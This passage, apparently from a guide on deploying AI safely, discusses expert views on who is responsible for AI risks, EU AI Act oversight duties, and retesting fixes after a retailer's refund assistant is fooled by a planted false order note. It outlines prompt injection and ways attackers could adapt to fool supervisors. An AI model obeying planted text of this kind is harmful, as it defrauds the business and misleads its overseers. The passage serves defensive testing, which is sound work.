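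In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose models had median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. The experts judged users and people affected by AI systems to be the most vulnerable groups, but rated users at most moderately responsible and gave affected people medians of 2 to 3 on most risks.

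One participant rejected the consensus that developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities, calling it "wrong-headed, as no system is expected to secure itself". This expert argued that the weakness is in the AI system, not the model. On this view, a developer that also runs its model as a service is responsible as a deployer. Another expert made a similar argument about privacy, saying that the deployer decides what data to collect, how long to keep it and who can see it, and that only the deployer deals directly with the people concerned.

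Experts on the other side pointed out that developers choose the defaults that everyone downstream inherits, and that a single improvement to a model can protect all its deployers. One expert argued that users have learned to skip the terms and conditions because they can't get the service without accepting them.

Part of the dispute comes from the meaning of "responsible". Saeri and colleagues defined it as a combination of who should act, who can act and who contributes to the harm, and they acknowledge that they did not ask about these separately. For prompt injection, the three questions can have different answers. One participant blamed a basic flaw in the models, which process all instructions in the same way whoever wrote them, but thought that only safeguards outside the model could reduce the danger. On that view, the developer would be the main cause, but the deployer would be best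 able to act. The ratings also cover whole classes of risk to society, including catastrophic ones, so they are a poor guide to who should fix a specific flaw, such as one in a refund screen.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that assessing models alone is the wrong starting point, because people, organisations and technology produce harm together. It compares this with Hurricane Katrina. After the levees failed, a $14.5 billion flood-control system was built, but weakened public services had also contributed to the deaths. The essay says deployers should assess the risks of their own uses and bring in outsiders with relevant expertise, since companies lack the independence to judge themselves.

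This argument fits the retailer, because even a model that resisted every planted instruction would leave the help desk as vulnerable as before. But responsibility shared by a whole system can end up belonging to nobody, as Saeri and colleagues also warn. The retailer can avoid this by giving each fix one named owner with the power to make it. For the false order note, the model supplier should reduce how often the model obeys planted text, and the retailer should restrict who can add notes. The user should have only a small task, such as reporting a strange summary, and only if the retailer has made reporting easy.

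### What EU law requires of human oversight

Some deployers also have legal duties. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers (broadly, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to:

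- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

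The retailer's refund assistant probably doesn't count as high-risk. A system that filters job applications generally does, and so would many medical systems like the eye clinic's scan reader. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most of the high-risk uses it lists, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A deployer should therefore take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act.

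Ditz and colleagues warn that attackers can target the overseers, so a deployer could follow Article 14 closely and still have insecure oversight. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, so testing the overseers belongs in security work as well as staff training.

### Testing the fixes

Once a fix is in place, the tester should run the same chain again under the same conditions. The supervisors should get new claims of the same kind and difficulty, because reusing the old ones would partly test their memory. Suppose they now approve 5 of 24 false claims, down from 16, but also hold 9 of 24 genuine claims, up from 3. The new screen helps them tell false claims from genuine ones, but three times as many honest customers have to wait. The retailer may accept this or look for what makes the genuine claims seem suspicious.

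Phishing retests are especially easy to misread. If the retailer used something like the hospital's holiday message before a training course and its password message afterwards, the click rate could fall from 31% to 2% even if the course taught nothing. The retailer should send half the staff one message before the course and the other message afterwards, and reverse the order for the other half.

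The tester should then try a variant, because an attacker will adapt to the fix. If supervisors now check the photo, a fraudster can send a picture of someone else's cracked television. The photo would then match the summary, and only the customer's refund history might raise doubts. If the help desk now calls supervisors back, an attacker might start by asking it to change the number on file. If a variant works, the fix blocks only one version of the attack and leaves the opening in place.

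A fix can also move the risk to someone else. The monthly cap on small refunds will send more claims to the supervisors. If a supervisor's shift grows from 120 claims to 160, her time per claim falls from three minutes to two and a quarter, and she may start approving large claims unread. Calling back may also lead colleagues to lend one another their logins when a supervisor is on holiday and doesn't answer. The tester should ask everyone next to the fix on the map what they now do differently, and repeat the noticing test with anyone whose workload has grown.

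No result lasts indefinitely, because the model, the staff and the attackers all change. The retailer should decide in advance which events require a new review:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model version | Planted text and the accuracy of summaries |
| The assistant gets a new tool, data source or permission | Every chain that could now reach it |
| A supplier, help desk company or contractor changes | Accounts, tokens and password resets |
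| A supervisor leaves, or claims rise by a quarter | The noticing test, at the new workload |
| The retailer or one of its suppliers has an incident or near miss | The chain that the attacker used, and a variant |
| A year passes without any of these | The whole map, and the two highest-ranked chains |

The rise of a quarter is a rule of thumb, and a retailer with idle supervisors could allow more. Each event needs an owner who will hear about it. The head of customer service knows when a supervisor resigns, but a new model version may be announced in an email that only the administrators read.
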